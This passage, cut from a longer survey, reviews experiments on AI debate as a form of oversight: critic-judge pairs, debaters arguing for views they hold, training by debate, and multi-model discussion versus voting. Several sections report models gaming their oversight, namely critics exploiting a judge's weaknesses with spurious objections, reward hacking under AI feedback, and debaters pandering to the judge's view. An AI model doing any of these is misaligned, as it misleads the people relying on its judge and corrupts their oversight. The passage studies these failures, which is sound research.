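| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped three of the five judges, mostly by getting them to accept fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the researchers consider the lower figure the safer estimate.

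In the three successful pairs, the critic spotted wrong solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it, much as the councillor in the bridge case relied on who was speaking.

This rule is a plausible guess, since it is based on only five pairs. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so these results don't show whether one condition alone would be enough.

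The rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. Given only the solution and that statement, the three successful judges reached the same verdict as they had with the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant, which would use about as much computing, didn't close the gap in the coding experiments.

This is good evidence for having someone else check an answer, but weaker evidence for adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree, so the two models took opposing positions only when the critic reported an error. If nothing after the first objection matters, the back-and-forth that people usually call debate adds little, at least when the judge can see the whole problem.

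### Arguing for a view the debater rejects

Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments test this by assigning one debater a false answer, but the debater isn't lying if it believes that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether models argue better for positions they already favour.

Researchers asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, several times each and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answers were consistent. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of every question, while a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. The researchers rated the debaters from their wins and losses, as in chess. All four had higher ratings when they argued for the view they had originally given.

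Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption about lying, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. In the debates where both models spoke at once, the judge heard each question 24 times, with different debaters and the arguments in different orders. On average, it chose its more frequent answer 84.5% of the time, compared with about 58% expected from random choices, so it had opinions too. If these resembled the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when arguing for their own views, even if they argued for both sides equally well.

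Another result fits that explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without labeling them. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. If the arguments for the model's own view weren't better, the judge probably preferred them for another reason.

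These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge got nearer the truth. It does suggest two practical problems. When the researchers described the judge as someone who would disagree with a model's original view, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side. If both debaters do this, disclosure suffers because neither argues against the judge's view. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won more often than expected by chance in nearly every pairing, an advantage that Kovařík and Carey's model allows for.

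### Training models by debate

The debaters in all of these experiments had finished training before the debate began. The original proposal was to train AI systems through debate, which demands more of the judge because the debaters can learn from thousands of its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind.

Developers often train a model by rewarding it when another AI model, the judge, approves of its answer. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The model can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly approves of, so that its reward goes up while its answers get worse, a problem known as reward hacking.

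The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, and the model learned from playing both parts. A third version rewarded the model for giving the correct answer. In the other two, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

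| What determined the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between an unaided judge and the right answers. The model also kept its accuracy for much longer. Without a critic, the judge became steadily less reliable during training, and the model's accuracy rose and then fell. Adding a critic largely prevented the judge's decline. Kenton and colleagues think this lasting reliability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

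The model stopped improving about 40% of the way through its training with debate, and the researchers don't know why. Another of their experiments suggests a possible reason. A critic trained on the right answers learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but a critic rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. Finding the truth (search) was apparently easier than getting this judge to accept it (recognition).

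More argument did help a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself, its reliability held up better if the solver could answer the critic. They saw no such benefit with the normal judge. That may explain why rebuttals made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges, who either could check the answer themselves or weren't checking much.

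The most encouraging results depended on limiting critiques to at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The limit kept the game balanced, and the researchers warn that without some such restriction, training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that their AI persuader lost its lead over coached human debaters when they restricted its speed and length. The drawback of a word limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

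A similar 2026 project by Wells and colleagues was less successful. Kenton and colleagues report that debate raised the solver's accuracy there, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They suspect the problems were too easy for the starting model. Nobody has yet shown that training by debate works on questions without checkable answers, where a judge may find it harder to tell a good argument from a persuasive one.

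### Discussion followed by a vote

Computer scientists also use the term "multi-agent debate" for a procedure in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and then vote or try to agree. No model has to defend a position, and there is no separate judge, so the results don't directly show whether debate between opponents before a judge leads to the truth.

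Models can instead vote without debating, which helps if they make different mistakes. If they discuss the question and all copy whoever spoke first, the group does no better than one model. Discussion therefore improves on voting only if it brings out enough good arguments to make up for the loss of independence.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested discussion and voting among small models that judged whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. In the discussions, three models gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration tested, whether the three were different models or copies of the same one. Voting without discussion raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

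A group could contribute little to this task because the judges could see the reference answer, and the best single model was already right 89.6% of the time. Judges gain little from discussion when they only have to compare two numbers, but they can still be talked out of a correct verdict.

Other comparisons have given mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Groups of models usually do modestly better than a single model. Justin Chen and colleagues (2024) had different models discuss problems to reach a consensus, and this method did up to 11.4% better than earlier single-model and multi-model methods. Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) found that, compared with other ways of reaching a decision, voting improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks and consensus improved it by 2.8% on knowledge questions. More rounds of discussion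 made their models' results worse. Kaushal and Singh, by contrast, found that the best single model did far better than the best form of group deliberation they tried.

The October 2026 experiment also compared these procedures, using panels of three AI judges that had read the same adversarial debate. The judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold a true general belief and others a false one.

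| How the panel decided | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% |
| Simple vote | 53.8% |
| Discussion, then individual answers | 50.0% |
| Discussion until they agreed | 44.0% |

The panels that had to agree did significantly worse than all the others. Judges in the minority often gave in, whether they were right or wrong. Those who were right abandoned the correct answer 26% of the time, and those who were wrong adopted it 18% of the time, though that difference could be chance.

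Discussion improved the results of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but made those of panels of seven identical models slightly worse. The mixed panels also had seven members, drawn from five different models and told to imitate people from different backgrounds. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't say which helped. They also didn't have the mixed panels vote without discussion, which might have worked just as well.
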